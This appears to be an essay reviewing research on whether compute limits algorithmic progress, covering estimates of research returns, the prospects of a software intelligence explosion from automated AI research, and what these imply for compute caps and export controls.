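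These delays follow largely from the assumption that compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model, the relation between training compute and time horizon, and it held fairly well for two families of AI models. That test provides no evidence that experiments limit algorithmic progress. If skilled researchers are the scarcer input, progress could continue with the same compute, especially once AI systems can do the research.

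### The software intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve the algorithms and data used to make AI, the improved systems do better research, and the cycle repeats, rapidly accelerating progress without better or more chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider this possible based on preliminary evidence. They cite figures from Anthropic, where AI wrote more than 80 percent of approved code by May 2026 and, by August, did 26 percent of research and development work with only high-level supervision.

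If AI systems do all the research, algorithmic progress speeds up if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1 and slows if they are below 1. Doubling cumulative research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. The threshold of 1 comes from the same kind of equation as before, with total research effort R in place of experimental compute, in which the growth rate of efficiency A is proportional to R^λ/A^β and r = λ/β. Doubling the AI systems' efficiency allows a developer to run twice as many of them on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases as A grows if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1.

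Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated r using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates for three areas of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that with returns at those levels and no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates of r are very uncertain because papers are a poor measure of effort and language-model researchers also borrow ideas from other fields.

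Cunningham and colleagues measured the strength of the feedback loop in another way. They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent since coding agents launched, but they think it has been rising.

### Two corrections to the returns

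In the essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho identifies two errors in the usual estimates of r. The first is assuming that efficiency improves about 3-fold a year, when Ho's best guess is now 10-fold. Correcting this raises r, because the same research effort has produced more progress. The second is counting gains from larger training runs as gains from research, and correcting that lowers r.

A second method from Ho and Whitfill shows how large the corrections could be. At OpenAI after late 2022, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds, based on its share of research spending, which makes total research input grow about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency gains of 3-fold a year then give

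r = ln(3)/ln(3.2) ≈ 0.95

The next table applies Ho's two corrections to this calculation, taking the size of the second from Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). That essay suggests that progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r and "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

| Measured progress per year | Share that needs growing training compute | r | r if experimental compute is also fixed |
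|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | None | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | None | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 3-fold | Half | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 10-fold | Half | 1.0 | 0.33 |

Ho expects the first correction to raise r several-fold, but with this method it only about doubles r, because the formula uses logarithms. The two corrections then almost exactly cancel, leaving r at the threshold. This result is a coincidence, because the inputs are rough and nobody has measured how much of the 10-fold progress depends on growing compute.

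The last column assumes that during a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows but the compute for their experiments doesn't. If labour contributes only a third of research input, the effective value of r is a third as large and falls below 1 in every row. However, labour's share of spending may be a poor guide to its contribution once there are a million automated researchers, who might design much more efficient experiments.

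In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu found that how well research labour can replace compute depends on how large experiments have to be. In their baseline model, extra labour can largely replace compute. When they assume that experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the two become strong complements, so extra labour achieves little without more compute. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover.

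Even recent models leave out the training-compute bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, explicitly excludes bottlenecks from both training and experimental compute. Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before writing the essay, but still possible. Ho puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year at about 15 percent.

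### Could automated researchers avoid the bottleneck?

Past progress may have needed growing compute only because human researchers didn't find enough improvements that work without more compute. Automated researchers could look for many scale-invariant changes, or for a new design that is far better at the scale already available. Ho thinks such inventions are probably hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already. But researchers whose compute budgets were growing had less reason to look, and a much larger or more capable workforce might find what they missed.

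Better data is the other possible way around the bottleneck. An automated workforce could write worked solutions and build training environments (sets of tasks with automatic checks) without increasing the size of the largest training run. If data caused much of the recent progress in benchmark scores, the slow progress in network designs at fixed compute matters less.

But improving data may become harder when AI systems surpass the people they learn from. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI systems are better than the best experts, they would have to produce better examples than any that exist, which takes compute. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because the extra difficulty would apply about equally to each later step. This assumes that the difficulty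 doesn't keep increasing as AI systems move further beyond human ability.

### Inventions that more compute might reveal

Forethought argues in an August 2026 essay that scale dependence could also be a reason to expect more progress in the future. If inventions are scale-invariant, researchers are searching a fixed pool of possible improvements, because larger training runs don't change which ones are useful. If inventions are scale-dependent, larger runs may add to the pool. In Forethought's example, an intelligence explosion starts after training runs have reached 10³² FLOP. Automated researchers might then find many algorithms that are useless at 10²⁷ FLOP, so progress at constant compute could be much faster than it would be today.

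The case for lowering expectations is more direct. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than forecasters thought, so they should expect less of it in future unless they have a reason to think otherwise. The possibility of undiscovered pools of improvements is a reason for wider uncertainty, but those pools could just as easily contain little. Developers whose compute has already stopped growing can't reach the next pool anyway.

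### Finding what works at scale

Scale dependence makes inventions harder to judge, because researchers normally test ideas in small models first. Suppose a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.8 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so it is worse than the existing one. If its gain grows as compute to the power 0.1, it matches the existing method at about 10²⁰ FLOP and is 4 times as efficient at 10²⁶. Another method might have a gain of 1.2 in the small test but fall below 1 in a large run. A researcher who tests only at 10¹⁹ FLOP will reject the first method and keep the second, even though the first is better in large runs.

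Lab researchers have run into the second problem. Ho's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho also thinks that people could have come up with training a model on human feedback or teaching it to reason in GPT-2's time, but that trying either on such a small model would probably have been a waste of time.

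Testing at several scales helps, but small errors grow when researchers extrapolate. If they measure the first method's gain at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP and the two measurements are off by 10 percent in opposite directions, the predicted gain at 10²⁶ FLOP changes from 4 to 2 or 8. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher whose argument Josephson discusses, points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs, which suggests that smaller experiments are informative enough. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, more than most independent researchers can afford.

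*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to discover 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The estimate for each innovation is the total compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the paper's experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimizer | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
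| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| SwiGLU activation function | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chinchilla allocation | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |

The experiments in the transformer paper together used about 0.3 percent of the compute in Gundlach and colleagues' 2023 budget for a single training run. At least for the transformer, the most important advance, this contradicts Josephson's conclusion that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop. The Chinchilla study used far more compute, but Porian and colleagues later reached the same result with much smaller experiments.

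Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, because they do the same calculation more efficiently. Among the others, the compute used per paper grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. About half of the 36 would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2.

The estimates leave out failed experiments, earlier research that a paper built on, and later tests in larger models, so discovery took more compute than estimated. But researchers with less compute might have designed experiments that needed less of it. Barnett also counts each innovation equally, so "half the innovations" may account for much more or much less than half the progress.

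### Large and small developers

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute, because the total gain over the LSTM is about 20-fold in very small runs and 3,360-fold at the 2023 budget.

This comparison makes the advantage look larger than it is, because few developers care how much compute an LSTM would have needed. A more direct measure is the difference in loss between the models of two developers, one with 100 times more compute than the other. According to the fitted scaling laws, the larger developer's reducible loss would be 27 percent lower if both used LSTMs and 35 percent lower if both used transformers. The transformer widened the gap, but it also improved the smaller developer's model at all but the smallest scales.

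The main objection to expecting the gap between large and small developers to keep growing is that small developers can copy published methods and distil larger models. However, copying and distilling only help them catch up, and large developers still reach new capabilities first.

Researchers disagree about whether export controls on AI chips will slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. Barnett thinks this is unlikely because those countries already have enough hardware for most discoveries. Josephson expects the controls to slow major breakthroughs without stopping smaller ones. Barnett's figures support the view that controls are unlikely to slow discovery, but a country that discovers or copies a scale-dependent method still needs large training runs to get most of the benefit.

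### Limits on training runs and limits on research

Some proposals would limit the size of training runs to prevent the development of dangerous AI, but better algorithms let developers do more under a fixed cap each year. One proposed international agreement, which Forethought discusses, would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, so it would also restrict algorithmic research, though it acknowledges that this is controversial.

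If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, developers training at a cap on training compute could match a current run 100 times larger after about four years. This would take more than eight years if progress were half as fast at fixed compute, and 38 years at the 13 percent a year implied by the list of scale-invariant changes. Forethought concludes that a cap would last longer than its supporters expect, which weakens the case for also restricting research.

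The strongest reason for caution is that a compute cap is meant to limit capabilities, not loss. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6-fold a year, the main estimate from benchmark scores, a 100-fold advantage would disappear in about two and a half years. Developers under a cap would also look for different innovations. Barnett expects scarcity to encourage ones suited to smaller systems, and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A cap could therefore work for a while and then weaken faster than the historical record of scale-invariant changes suggests.

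Other proposals would let compute grow while slowing algorithmic research. A plan called AI 2040, for example, would allow training runs to grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. Forethought thinks slowing research under these conditions would be harder than it looks, because growing compute makes scale-dependent inventions easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of the 1,000 times a good one would achieve, and researchers would almost certainly notice it.

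That argument assumes that the gains from important future inventions will grow steeply with scale, as the transformer's did. If those inventions are more like better optimizers, whose gains change little with scale, extra compute won't make them much more obvious. Governments could also restrict which methods developers use in the largest training runs, even if they couldn't stop people from discovering those methods. To enforce such a rule, inspectors would need to recognize a forbidden method in a company's training code.
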